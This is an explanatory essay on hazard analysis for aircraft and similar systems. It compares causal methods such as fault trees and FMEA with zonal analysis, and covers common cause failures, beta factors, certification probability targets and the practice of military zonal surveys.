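# Hazard enumeration and zonal analysis for systems with many diffuse failure causes

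## What do engineers mean by a hazard, a cause and a zone?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could injure people. Engineers apply it to systems such as aircraft, warships, missiles and nuclear plants, in two broad ways. Causal enumeration means listing the individual causes of an accident and their combinations. Its usual tools are the fault tree, a diagram that traces one unwanted event down to basic causes, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists the ways each component can fail and follows the effects upward through the system. Zonal analysis means examining one physical region of the system at a time to see what the things in it could do to each other. Civil aviation guidance provides for both. Choosing where to put the effort becomes hard when an accident has very many minor causes scattered through the machine.

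### A fuel union above a hot valve

Inspectors surveying an aircraft noticed a fuel supply union (a coupling between two lengths of pipe) above a bleed air valve. Bleed air is hot compressed air from the engines, and the inspectors estimated that the valve's surface could get hotter than the auto-ignition temperature of fuel, at which fuel catches fire without a spark. Nothing in the design would stop leaking fuel from running down onto the valve. Jones and Wilson (2016) give this as a worked example in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*. They wrote the guidance at QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, for people responsible for the safety of UK military aircraft.

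A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident. Here the hazard is a joint that may leak fuel above a surface that may ignite it, and the accident is the fire. Jones and Wilson define a zonal hazard more narrowly, as an unsafe interaction between one system and another system or structure that arises from their relative positions. They define a cause as an event or property that must be present for the hazard to exist, such as a leak from the union or the temperature of the valve. The leak is a fault, but the valve may be hot even when it is working correctly, so an engineer who lists only failures will miss that cause.

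The accident sequence is the chain of events from the causes to the harm, including anything that helps or hinders it, such as distance or a physical barrier. In the fuel union example, fuel leaks, falls onto the valve and ignites. Jones and Wilson suggest putting a shield over the hot surface, which would add a barrier to the sequence.

A zone is a bounded physical region that engineers analyse as a unit, such as a wheel well or the space behind an access panel. The maintenance documents for British military aircraft normally define zones already, and Jones and Wilson advise analysts to keep to them. A cross-zonal hazard has its cause in one zone and does its harm in another. On one aircraft, for example, ageing seals in a wing tank let fuel leak along the wing, from where it could travel to an ignition source elsewhere.

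Suppose two engineers analyze the compartment that holds the union and the valve. One draws a fault tree. She writes "fire in the compartment" at the top and puts an AND gate beneath it, because a fire needs both fuel and a source of ignition. An OR gate on the fuel side collects every joint, pipe and seal that might leak, since any one leak is enough. Another OR gate on the ignition side collects hot surfaces and damaged wires. She is following the rule in Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, an early guide to the method. An event that would by itself bring about the next one up goes under an OR gate. Otherwise, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient and uses an AND gate. The union and the valve end up on different branches, and the tree need not show that one is above the other. She can add that as a condition only if she already knows it, and a diagram of how the fuel system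 functions doesn't show it.

The other engineer opens the panel, photographs the union and the valve, and notes that there is no shield between them. He records fire and explosion as the accident, along with its severity. He needs no failure rate to do this, but his entry covers only this compartment and doesn't show how often such a union leaks.

An FMEA can miss hazards if the analyst doesn't trace the effects of each failure far enough. Boeing's guide gives the example of a leak in an engine fuel line. A reliability analysis would normally consider only whether the leak makes the engine run out of tolerance. A safety analysis also has to consider the loss of power, the effect on the accessories that the engine drives, the loss of range, and the possibility that the escaped fuel burns, all of which can follow from that one failed component.

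### Diffuse causes

Diffuse causes are individually minor, very numerous and spread through a system. The standard examples are pipe joints, wire insulation and seals. Most of Jones and Wilson's illustrations are of this kind, including a torn piece of insulation that left a bleed air component exposed, and hydraulic pipes that chafed against neighbouring clips in a helicopter. Among the hazards they found, a high proportion ended in fire and explosion, and many of those began with a possible leak from a pipe union or something similar.

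Such causes are hard to analyze one at a time, first because there are so many of them. An imaginary aircraft with 300 joints that might leak and 50 places that might ignite the fluid has 15,000 possible pairs, nearly all of them harmless because the joint and the ignition source are too far apart. An analyst working from a parts list cannot quickly tell which few matter.

The likelihood estimates are also poor. Jones and Wilson concede that a representative leak rate for a union is difficult to establish because the manufacturer's claimed performance seldom matches performance in service, people do not record every leak, and the source of a leak can be hard to find. Ordinary maintenance records do not capture the zone either. The analyst can usually get only a fleet-wide average, which may be a poor guide to the leak rate of a particular union above a hot valve.

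Even without these difficulties, the lists tend to be incomplete. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for aircraft manufacturers, states that engineers who work upward from components typically identify only the dominant ways of failing. It adds that an exhaustive FMEA of every piece is not practically feasible for modern units built from microcircuits. Torn insulation is a further problem because it comes from damage or a maintenance error after the aircraft has left the factory, so it won't appear in any design drawing.

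### Independence and common cause failure

Much of aviation safety depends on having more than one of each important part. This approach assumes that the parts are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. When several supposedly independent parts fail through one shared cause, engineers call this a common cause failure.

*Common Cause Failures* (2008), training-course notes from the consultancy R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, compares the service record of an airliner's three-channel electrical power system with a prediction made by assuming that its channels fail independently. Total failure happened several hundred times more often than predicted. The firm does not name the aircraft or give the number of failures, so the multiple deserves some caution, and faults that lie undetected until maintenance can also upset the simple prediction.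 But the firm attributes most of the gap to channels that were not independent, and it reports significant differences for hydraulic systems as well.

The notes give examples of how this happens. One crew switched off every generator because the electrical frequency appeared to be out of tolerance, but the fault was in the frequency meter that all the channels shared. On a test flight, a system meant to prevent stalls operated just after take-off because somebody had wrongly set up a microswitch in each of its two channels, so having a second channel gave little protection.

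Parts can also share a location, so Jones and Wilson class zonal hazards as a type of common cause failure. ASEMS Online's *Zonal Hazard Analysis*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, gives the example of an electrical junction box mounted below a water pipe. The two have no functional connection, so an analyst who studies each system separately may find nothing wrong with either. The guidance also describes a steam leak that keeps the operator away from the place where he could shut it off.

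Civil aviation divides the search for shared causes into three analyses, which the FAA describes as follows:

- Zonal safety analysis (ZSA) checks the equipment in each zone against installation standards, interference between systems and maintenance errors.
- Particular risk analysis takes events from outside the systems concerned, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and examines what each could damage at once.
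- Common mode analysis tests whether failures that the safety assessment treats as independent really are so, given shared errors in design, manufacture or maintenance.

These categories overlap. The FAA counts leaking fluids among the particular risks, so the fuel union could come up in a particular risk analysis as well as a zonal one. Jones and Wilson admit that particular risks could arguably fall within a zonal study, but say that analysts usually leave them out because they need specialist skills. Their own method, zonal hazard analysis (ZHA), is the British military counterpart of ZSA. It must also describe hazards and assess their risk, which ZSA does not do without extra work.

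### When is a risk acceptable?

Civil certification relies partly on numbers to decide whether a hazard requires action. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It requires every such condition to be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. The FAA issued its current guidance in August 2024 along with a rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardised the criteria for systems on transport aircraft. The FAA states that its categories and probability terms match those of the European regulator, EASA.

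The figure comes from a rather rough estimate made in the 1960s, during work on Concorde. The British authorities took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million flight hours for all such accidents together. Adding up every hazard to prove the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10^-9 per flight hour. The figure therefore depends on a short list of identified conditions. Each condition can have any number of causes, but their combined rate has to fit within its share.

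The FAA does not rely on the figure alone. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. A good calculation is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. If a fire beneath the fuel union could destroy the aircraft, the arrangement would break the single-failure rule whatever the leak rate, because the valve can be hot in normal use and one leak is then enough to start the fire.

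British military practice starts with a different test. The duty holder, who is responsible for an aircraft type, must show that the risks to life are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive accepts, in guidance that Jones and Wilson cite, that absolute safety is not possible, and it is not reasonable to spend disproportionate resources on a marginal benefit. For the fuel union, the duty holder would have to decide whether the cost of a shield is out of proportion to the risk that it removes. A low probability supports leaving the design alone, but is not sufficient reason to do so if the shield is easy to fit.

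Under the military rules, the probability of losing an aircraft, summed over all causes, should be of the order of 10^-6 per flying hour, or 10^-7 for aircraft that carry passengers. These targets can't be compared directly with the civil figure of 10^-9, which applies to each failure condition separately. A hundred conditions at 10^-9 each would add up to 10^-7, the military target for passenger aircraft.

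Engineers record the results in a hazard log and a safety case. The hazard log is the running record of a system's hazards, their causes, controls and status. The safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Diffuse causes complicate both. Hydraulic fluid could meet sparking wires in many zones of an aircraft, and Jones and Wilson warn that a separate entry for each place would make the log too large to manage. They would rather group these entries under one hazard and keep the locations in the text. As for the safety case, they point out that no British military regulation directly compels a duty holder to carry out a ZHA. But it is difficult to see how one could argue that zonal risks are ALARP without some strategy for finding them.

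### Where the two methods came from

Ericson (1999), in a set of slides, credits the fault tree method to H. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who developed it with A. Mearns for the US Air Force to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The history starts in 1961 in Ericson's account and in 1962 in Boeing's guide, but the earlier date may refer to the first work and the later one to the first report. Boeing then applied the method to Minuteman and adapted it to aircraft, including its supersonic transport project. The nuclear industry also adopted it. From 1975, staff and contractors of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, attended a short course on system safety and reliability, which later led to a handbook on fault trees.

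Zonal analysis has no such clear starting point. By December 1996 it was included in ARP 4761, the industry guidelines for assessing the safety of civil aircraft, and Pumfrey (1999) included ZHA with fault trees and FMEA in a survey of existing techniques in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*. Many British military aircraft had entered service before the technique became established. Jones and Wilson write that it is not known how far anyone considered zonal hazards on those types, and later modifications may have invalidated any analyses that existed.

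## How does tracing causes work, and where does it fail when causes are many?

Engineers call the unwanted event at the head of a fault tree the top event. The analyst works down from it through the AND and OR gates until she reaches basic events, which are failures she doesn't break down further, usually because she already has a failure rate for them.

### A tree with five causes

Politecnico di Milano's *FTA ETA Exercise Session* (2026) includes a student problem small enough to work by hand. The top event is the rupture of a water tank, and there are five basic events. The tank may be defective (T). The relief valve, which should let out excess pressure, may jam shut (R). The gas valve may jam open (G), the controller may fail to close the gas valve (C), or the temperature monitor may fail (M).

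A defective tank is enough to cause a rupture, so it goes directly under an OR gate. The other route is excess pressure, which requires the burner to keep heating the water while the relief valve stays shut. Those two conditions go under an AND gate. The burner will keep heating if any one of G, C or M occurs, so these three go under another OR gate. The whole tree is then:

Rupture = T or (R and (G or C or M))

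Multiplying out the bracket gives four combinations: T alone, R with G, R with C, and R with M. These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. A defective tank with a jammed relief valve would also rupture, but that combination is not minimal because the defect alone is enough to cause the rupture.

In the exercise, each basic event has a probability of 0.1. The chance that the burner keeps heating is therefore 1 − 0.9^3, or 0.271. Multiplying by 0.1 for the relief valve gives 0.0271, and combining that with the tank defect gives 0.124. It is quicker to add the probabilities of the cut sets: 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.13. This sum is slightly too high because it counts some cases twice, such as a defective tank whose relief valve and gas valve have also jammed. The error shrinks as the events become rarer. If each probability were 0.001,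 the two answers would differ by less than one part in 100,000, so engineers normally use the sum.

The cut sets are useful even without numbers. A set with only one event is a single failure that can cause the accident by itself. Since R appears in all three other sets, the relief valve is the obvious part to test more often.

### The same tank in an FMEA

An analyst doing a failure modes and effects analysis starts at the other end, with the parts. Some of the rows for the tank might look like this:

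| Part | How it fails | Effect if everything else works |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Jams shut | None until the water overheats |
| Relief valve | Sticks open | Hot water or steam escapes and could scald someone |
| Gas valve | Jams open | Water overheats and the relief valve opens |
| Temperature monitor | Reads too high | Controller shuts off the gas and the water goes cold |

The scalding hazard does not appear in the fault tree because the analyst was asking only about rupture. She would need a second tree with scalding as its top event, and she would have to think of that event first. Going through the parts one by one is a good way to find hazards that nobody has named.

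The jammed relief valve, however, looks almost harmless in its row. The analyst normally fills in each row assuming that everything else is working, so she can easily overlook the combinations shown in the tree. She can add a note about what happens if the water also overheats, but she can't do this for every pair of failures in a large machine.

### Causes that nobody lists

Leaving a cause out of a fault tree makes the calculated probability too low. Measuring how much is missing is hard because it requires an independent record of what actually went wrong. One of the few direct checks comes from hospitals, which borrowed FMEA from engineering.

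In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) examined the work of two teams in the same English hospital trust who had separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Results published separately show that each team listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were common to both lists. Shebl and her colleagues compared the teams' findings with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

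Twenty-two incidents is a small number, and hospital staff do not report everything that goes wrong. Engineers might also do better with a machine, which has a parts list, than the teams did with a hospital ward. But a missed dose is not an obscure failure, so the teams did not overlook it simply because they ran out of time before reaching the rare cases.

A parts list also helps less when the danger comes from interactions between parts. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, write that engineers have used FMEA and fault trees extensively on analogue controls in nuclear plants. They consider the two methods "not fully suitable" for digital controls, because analysts can miss failures in the interactions between a digital system and the plant, or among the system's own components.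 They are presenting an alternative, so they have some reason to stress the weaknesses of the older methods, but their alternative keeps the fault tree and adds a search for unsafe control actions.

### Lists that are too long to assess

Even a complete list may be too long to assess properly. The usual remedy is to screen it by dropping any combination of causes whose probability is below some threshold. This is reasonable for a few items but can go badly wrong for thousands.

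Suppose an analyst is working to the civil ceiling of 10^-9 per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. She drops every combination below 10^-11 because each accounts for less than a hundredth of the ceiling. If there are 2,000 combinations at 5 × 10^-12 each, she drops all of them, even though together they total 10^-8, ten times the ceiling. An aircraft could easily have that many pairs of leaks and ignition sources.

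This error is avoidable when every combination is already in the model with a number attached, because a computer can keep a running total of what it discards. It is much harder to avoid when the analyst screens by judgement while still drawing the tree. If she leaves out a pipe joint because one joint hardly matters, that joint never enters the model, so the computer can't include it in the total.

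*International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) shows how much probability a list of the largest causes can leave out. Six organisations each modelled the same reactor protection system, the equipment that detects trouble in a nuclear reactor and triggers the safety systems. To compare their models, they exchanged the 100 largest minimal cut sets for each event. The whole system could fail if many of its processor modules failed together. The Dutch team's top 100 included 26 cut sets of this kind, with a total probability of 6.75 × 10^-6, and the largest made up less than a quarter of that total. The Korean team's top 100 ended partway through the same series of small contributions, so its total was only 4.65 × 10^-6, about 30% less. The cut-off distorted only this comparison, because the teams took their overall results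 from the full models.

Long lists can also inflate the estimated risk. The protection system had 16 identical input modules, and there are 65,519 ways for two or more of them to fail together. None of the available software could handle all the combinations. Two teams used a built-in simplification that treated any shared failure of four or more modules as a failure of all 16. This made the modules' estimated contribution to risk about ten times larger than in the other models, because most such failures would not have disabled the system.

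FMEA teams usually shorten their lists by rating each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, then multiplying the three scores to get a risk priority number. They address the failures with the highest numbers first. Shebl and colleagues object that the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but there is no reason to think it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. A failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 gets the same 192 as one with scores of 8, 3 and 8, though the second is far more severe. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first failure's number and only 24 to the second's.

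People also disagree about the scores. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British centre individually scored 34 failures in lung radiotherapy. For half of the failures, their ratings of severity, occurrence or detectability varied by more than five points. Detectability seems especially hard to agree on. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface-guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and therapists gave significantly different detectability scores to 44% of the failures, perhaps because the physicists had designed many of the checks and knew what they would catch. Teams often settle such differences by discussion, but agreeing on a score does not show that it is right.

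### Causes that are not independent

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the inputs are independent. If two channels fail independently, each with a probability of 10^-4 per flight, the probability that both fail on the same flight is 10^-4 × 10^-4, or 10^-8.

Now suppose that 2% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel. The probability of a shared failure is 0.02 × 10^-4, or 2 × 10^-6, which is 200 times the original answer. The remaining 98% of failures can still coincide by chance, but this adds only about 10^-8.

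The 2% is called the beta factor. It is the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with its partner. If p is the probability that one channel fails and β is the beta factor, then:

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β) × p)^2 + β × p

For small values of β and p, the shared term is larger than the independent term by a factor of about β/p, so the independence assumption causes the largest proportional error when the components are very reliable. If each channel failed only once in 100,000 flights, the same 2% would make the simple answer 2,000 times too low. Adding a third identical channel would not help much. With channels that each fail once in 10,000 flights, the simple calculation would put the probability that all three fail at 10^-12, but a cause that disables every channel would still occur with probability 2 × 10^-6.

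For the three-channel airliner power system whose service record was several hundred times worse than predicted, R.G.W. Cherry & Associates put the failure rate of each channel at about 9.5 × 10^-4 per flight. If the channels failed independently, the rate of total failure would be 8.6 × 10^-10 per flight. If "several hundred" means 500, shared failures could account for the whole gap even if they made up only 0.05% of each channel's failures. A fraction that small would be very hard to notice by looking at the failures of single channels.

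A single beta factor is rather crude for more than two components because it assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. The alpha factor model instead uses separate fractions for failures of exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (Picoco and Rychkov, 2024) applies published fractions to four emergency diesel generators. Only about 1.3% of failure events involve more than one generator. Each generator has a nearly 3% chance of failing during a 24-hour run, so if failures were independent, all four would fail in about 6 of every ten million runs. Shared causes raise this to about 1,700 in the model, which is more than 250 times as many.

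Under the US nuclear regulator's definition, which Picoco and Rychkov quote, the generators in that model need only fail from one shared cause within a period short enough to put the mission in doubt, not all at the same moment.

These fractions are hard to measure because shared failures are rare. If an operator has recorded 100 failures of a component and two of them were shared, the best estimate of beta is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. A new design has no failure record, so analysts borrow values from older equipment. The reactor study by Porthin and colleagues took its hardware values mainly from experience with analogue controls, although the system was digital. There was even less evidence for software. Most of the teams assumed that if one copy of a program failed, the identical copies would fail too, while the German team assumed that this was much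 less likely.

The standard formulas are also open to question. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has an equation for a two-channel system with the same two terms as the one above, plus allowances for testing and repair. In a seminar on reliability standards, Brissaud (2022) called the standard's simplified equations "not fully explained" and doubtful, and warned that engineers can get wrong results by using them when their assumptions don't hold.

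Channels can also become dependent without a single event that affects them both. When one channel fails, the others may have to carry more load, which makes them more likely to fail. Age can also make both channels more likely to fail. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates describe a component whose failure rate rises from 2 × 10^-4 to 5 × 10^-4 per hour over 10,000 flight hours. If both channels have components of that age, the chance of a double failure is 6.25 times what it was when the aircraft was new.

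### Six teams and one reactor

The reactor study is also a rare test of whether different analysts reach the same answer with fault trees. All six organisations worked from the same description of a fictional plant, whose protection system had four physically separate divisions with two subsystems each. The teams shared one model of the pumps and valves, but each built its own model of the digital equipment. These models ranged from 64 to 5,857 basic events.

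The first results varied so widely that the teams could learn little else from them. They varied mainly because the teams had chosen different groups of components that could fail together. Once the teams agreed on a common, deliberately cautious set of groups, the probability that the system would fail to signal a reactor shutdown ranged from 2.4 × 10^-4 to 5.4 × 10^-4, a factor of a little over two. The amount of detail made almost no difference. The French model with 64 basic events gave 2.50 × 10^-4, and the Korean model with 2,664 gave 2.38 × 10^-4.

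The teams then repeated the calculation assuming that the two subsystems in each division were completely independent of each other. The probability of failing to signal a shutdown fell roughly a thousandfold, to between 1.2 × 10^-7 and 3.4 × 10^-7. Porthin and colleagues write that both assumptions had their merits. Competent engineers could therefore reasonably differ on a choice that changed the result far more than adding thousands of basic events did. The estimated frequency of core damage for the whole plant fell by less than half, because the simplified plant had no backups for its mechanical systems and their failures dominated the total.

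This is fairly good evidence that fault trees are repeatable once the analysts agree on what can fail together, but weak evidence that they are complete, because all the teams started with the same description and would have shared any omission in it. The comparison also exposed some ordinary mistakes that a team working alone might not have caught, including a failure rate misread as per hour instead of per day.

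Analysts were already making such comparisons in the 1980s. For the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams tried to identify and quantify dependent failures in the auxiliary feedwater system of Germany's Grohnde reactor. Disagreement can also arise within a single project. Mauri complained in *Integrating Safety Analysis Techniques, Supporting Identification of Common Cause Failures* (2000) that engineers apply different methods to different models of a design at different stages, often with inconsistent results.

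### Can analysts add the shared causes to the tree?

Defenders of fault trees can reply that an analyst is free to enter a shared cause as an event like any other. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates say that detailed fault trees and FMEAs can identify common mode failures, and the water tank shows how. Suppose that the controller not only closes the gas valve but also opens the relief valve. Controller failure (C) now belongs on both sides of the AND gate:

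Excess pressure = (R or C) and (G or C or M)

Multiplying this out gives three cut sets: C alone, R with G, and R with M. A controller failure alone can now burst the tank. If each event has a probability of 0.001, an analyst who multiplies the two sides as if they were independent will get about 6 × 10^-6 for excess pressure. The cut sets give the correct answer, about 10^-3. An analyst can find this single failure without inspecting the tank, because the wiring diagram shows the controller's two jobs.

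*On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014) describes how the Swedish manufacturer Saab routinely does this kind of check for military aircraft. Analysts go through the AND gates and write down the assumption behind each one, for example that no single failure will prevent both manual and automatic activation of the emergency battery. They then test that assumption against a checklist of things the gate's inputs might share, including power or air supplies, software, connectors, location, wiring routes and manufacturer.

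In the battery example, the analysts found two circuit breakers with the same technology and manufacturer. They accepted the arrangement because the supplier's FMEA covered manufacturing defects and the failure rates met the requirements. The analysts asked the right question, but their answer is not very convincing because it relies on data about single failures. The failure rate of one breaker does not show how often a bad batch would disable both.

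Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that the check is time-consuming and that considering every possible common cause in a fault tree is difficult. Analysts can answer the checklist's questions about location only if they know where everything is. Analysts also apply the checklist to pairs of failures that somebody has already joined with an AND gate or identified as backups for each other.

A beta factor partly accounts for shared causes that nobody has named, which is an advantage over a plain list. But it applies to similar components that do the same job, such as two generators or two channels. It doesn't cover the fuel union and the hot valve beneath it, since neither backs up the other. An analyst can add that pair to the tree only after somebody has noticed it.

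## How is an aircraft analysed zone by zone?

Zonal analysis is an organised way to notice pairs like the fuel union and the hot valve. *Method to Assist Zonal Safety Analysis for Large Civil Aircrafts* (Song, 2022) describes this work at a Shanghai institute that designs Chinese airliners. The institute's aircraft usually have dozens of zones.

Zones normally sit inside larger regions. In *A Zonal Safety Analysis Methodology for Preliminary Aircraft Systems and Structural Design*, Chen and Fielding divide up the N3-X, a NASA concept for an airliner that would use liquid hydrogen to cool its electric motors. They split it into eight major zones, covering areas such as the fuselage, the wings and the landing gear, then into sub-major zones and finally into zones. For example, zones 261 and 262, which hold the hydrogen tanks in the rear fuselage, belong to sub-major zone 260, which belongs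 to major zone 200. Jones and Wilson suggest that analysts treat two zones as one if there is no physical barrier between them.

### Three checks in each zone

The civil method, the zonal safety analysis (ZSA) in ARP 4761, checks basic installation, interference between systems, and maintenance errors.

To check basic installation, the analyst compares each item with the rules for designing and fitting it, such as how far apart two pipes must be or how to support a cable. Johansson and colleagues give examples from Saab's military aircraft. Some equipment sat on rubber mounts without mechanical stops. If the rubber gave way, the equipment could fall and damage several backup functions at once, so the designers added stops. Elsewhere, pipes from hydraulic systems that were supposed to be separate ran through the same clamp.

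To check for interference, the analyst considers what each item could do to its neighbours if it failed. Saab's designers had run a vent tube full of fuel vapour alongside a hot bleed air tube, and had put coolant pipes inside the fuel tanks, where a leak could have contaminated the fuel and stopped the engine. They rerouted both. They had also placed a set of batteries so close to a fuel tank and fuel pipes that overheating could have caused an explosion. There was not enough room to separate them, so the designers had to move the batteries and start again with a different concept.

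The analyst also considers what maintenance errors people could make when working in the zone. A mechanic might leave behind a small object that blocks a pipe or short-circuits a wire, so Saab's designers eliminated places where such objects would be hard to find. The analyst also needs to know how people will do the work. On the N3-X, mechanics would have to tilt each hydrogen tank to remove it because the access panel is shorter than the tank.

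The inspection requires a list of installation rules and a list of each component's external failure modes, which are the ways its failure could affect things around it. If a hydraulic pump fails, for example, the system loses pressure, but the external failure modes might include spraying fluid or throwing off fragments. Analysts take much of the second list from the FMEA, so even a zonal analysis depends partly on causal enumeration. The inspector checks the zone against both lists and records every departure from the rules and every possible interference. The designers must then change the design or show in the aircraft's safety assessment that the effect is acceptable.

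Both lists depend on experience. ARP 4761 includes experience among the inputs, but Chen and Fielding complain that it gives no sources for it, which leaves a new designer with little guidance. They found no aerospace rules for installing liquid hydrogen tanks, so they borrowed from standards for hydrogen-powered road vehicles. Saab, by contrast, has a database of incidents going back to its first aircraft, which its analysts use to write their checklists.

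Chen and Fielding also point out that ARP 4761 has no step for rating how serious a finding is. They added a matrix of severity and probability from another guideline and tried it on the N3-X. Of their 56 findings, they rated 10 extremely high risk, 7 high, 33 medium and 6 low. One of the most serious was that a hydrogen tank might crack under loads from the fuselage, whose effect on the tank nobody had studied in detail. The ratings are judgements by people who had worked on the aircraft's design, and the aircraft has never flown. The exercise shows that a zonal analysis can produce plenty of findings at an early stage, but not how many of them would matter in service.

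### Inspecting a drawing or an aircraft

Saab used to carry out its ZSAs on a prototype or demonstrator. By then everything was in place, so inspectors had trouble seeing into the crowded spaces, and mistakes were expensive to correct. The company now starts with a three-dimensional computer model, which analysts can view from any angle and use to measure the distance between two items. Because the analysis starts earlier, analysts have to review and update it several times as the design changes.

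Software can also search for interactions. Song gives the example of pipes that carry air at 200 to 250°C, which might leak at 62 places in one type of aircraft. Engineers modelled a jet of hot air, typically 40 inches long, at each place, and the software identified the equipment that the jet would hit. This is a sensible way to handle diffuse causes because nobody has to decide in advance which leaks to consider. However, it covers only one kind of cause, which somebody must first think of. Song claims that such methods find problems more efficiently than traditional inspections but gives no figures for the comparison.

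Drawings and computer models do not show later damage, such as torn insulation. An inspector can see such damage on a real aircraft but cannot reach everything, and Song lists the insides of the wings and of the pylons that hold the engines as out of sight. ASEMS Online therefore advises analysts to begin with drawings, mock-ups or simulations and also to examine the first representative installation.

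The civil guidelines have changed since 1996, though probably not much for zonal analysis. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) replaced ARP 4761 and has a European counterpart. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a guide from a company that sells software for managing these assessments, lists the main additions, including assessments of the aircraft as a whole and an analysis of cascading effects. The guide still includes ZSA as one of the three common cause analyses and mentions no change to the ZSA procedure.

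SAE International also states that the revision does not cover the safety assessment of products already in service, and refers readers to separate documents for that. This limit is important for armed forces, which may keep an aircraft for decades.

### Two pipes that pass the test

Jones and Wilson show what can go wrong when an operator relies on an old ZSA. Suppose the checklist requires the gap between two hydraulic pipes in a zone to meet the military design standard, and the inspector correctly marks it as compliant. Over the next few years, an accidental knock, gradual deterioration or a maintenance error closes the gap. The pipes then rub against each other until one leaks flammable fluid into the zone.

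In the ZSAs that Jones and Wilson have seen, a compliant item almost never led to further action. The staff responsible for the aircraft then tended to assume that the item could not contribute to an accident. Manufacturers had carried out most of these analyses and recorded very few departures from the rules and few cases of interference. Jones and Wilson suggest that the manufacturers may have fixed the problems during design, been too optimistic about how their equipment would behave in service, or not searched thoroughly.

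The first explanation would reflect well on the manufacturers, but we cannot tell which is right without looking at the aircraft. Jones and Wilson do not say how many ZSAs they reviewed or how many hazards the manufacturers missed. QinetiQ also carries out the alternative analysis, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But their example of the pipes is convincing even without statistics, because a rule about the gap in a new aircraft cannot guarantee the gap ten years later.

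Inspectors might catch this problem if their checklist included a question about whether the gap could close in service. But ASEMS Online warns that a checklist depends on the knowledge of the people who compile it, and inspectors may overlook anything not on it.

Jones and Wilson also object that even a good checklist does not give enough information to work out the risk of an accident. Each item covers a single issue, and the answer is usually only whether the aircraft complies. To assess the risk, an analyst needs a described hazard, such as "fluid from a chafed hydraulic pipe could ignite on damaged wiring". The analyst can then estimate how often the pipe might leak and how often the wiring might spark, judge how bad the fire would be, and decide whether moving the pipe is worth the cost.

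Describing a hazard also shows when one cause could lead to different accidents. The chafing pipes that surveyors found on a helicopter supplied the tail rotor control. A leak could start a fire, or it could make the pilot lose control even without a fire. The original design had left too little clearance, so the owner could reduce both risks by moving the pipes, but an analyst would have to assess each risk separately.

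Jones and Wilson would keep the old ZSA because some of its entries already identify hazards or possible causes. A recorded interference between two systems amounts to a zonal hazard, and a failed checklist item may be one of its causes. For a new aircraft, they would turn the unresolved entries into described hazards, assess the risks, and have someone independent examine a sample of zones. If the sample reveals credible hazards that the ZSA missed, they would do a complete zonal hazard analysis (ZHA).

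For a mid-life aircraft with a sound zonal safety analysis (ZSA), they would concentrate on what has changed, including modifications, new kinds of flying and the effects of age. Older aircraft often lack reliable records of the original design and later changes. In such cases, they have found that a new survey of the whole aircraft is likely to be cheaper than trying to piece together the missing evidence.

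### Preparing a military survey

An analyst starts a whole-aircraft ZHA by deciding what to leave out. Jones and Wilson acknowledge that it is hard to support a claim to have found every zonal hazard, because nobody is likely to know all the ways each component can malfunction. An analyst may be able to predict how a fuel control valve will fail, but probably not how integrated electronics will. Even a simple physical interaction can be hard to trace. If a pipe presses against a large bundle of wires, the analyst might have to find out what every wire does, and accurate wiring diagrams are rare for old aircraft.

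The team therefore has to balance completeness against cost, and record each exclusion as an assumption so later readers know what the analysis covers. It must also decide whether to include equipment the aircraft carries only for certain missions, and whether to survey a variant that is about to leave service.

The results are supposed to apply to the whole fleet, so Jones and Wilson want an aircraft that has had its normal maintenance and all the standard modifications. If there are several variants, the team can survey one fully and then inspect only the differences on the others. Training airframes are useful because instructors have often stripped them to show students how they work, but the team must also inspect an aircraft that represents the fleet.

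The inspection team should include safety engineers with mechanical and electronic backgrounds. Mechanics from the squadron can identify components and describe what tends to go wrong with them, and pilots can judge how much a particular interaction would matter in flight. The manufacturer can supply details such as operating temperatures. Jones and Wilson recommend having the same people do both the survey and the risk assessment, a lesson they draw from the inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006.

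Inspection times depend mainly on how much is in each zone:

| Contents of the zone | Time to inspect |
|---|---|
| Mainly structure, no system components | 0.5 hours |
| One or two system components | 1 to 2 hours |
| Several system components | 2 to 4 hours |
| A large number of system components | 4 to 8 hours |

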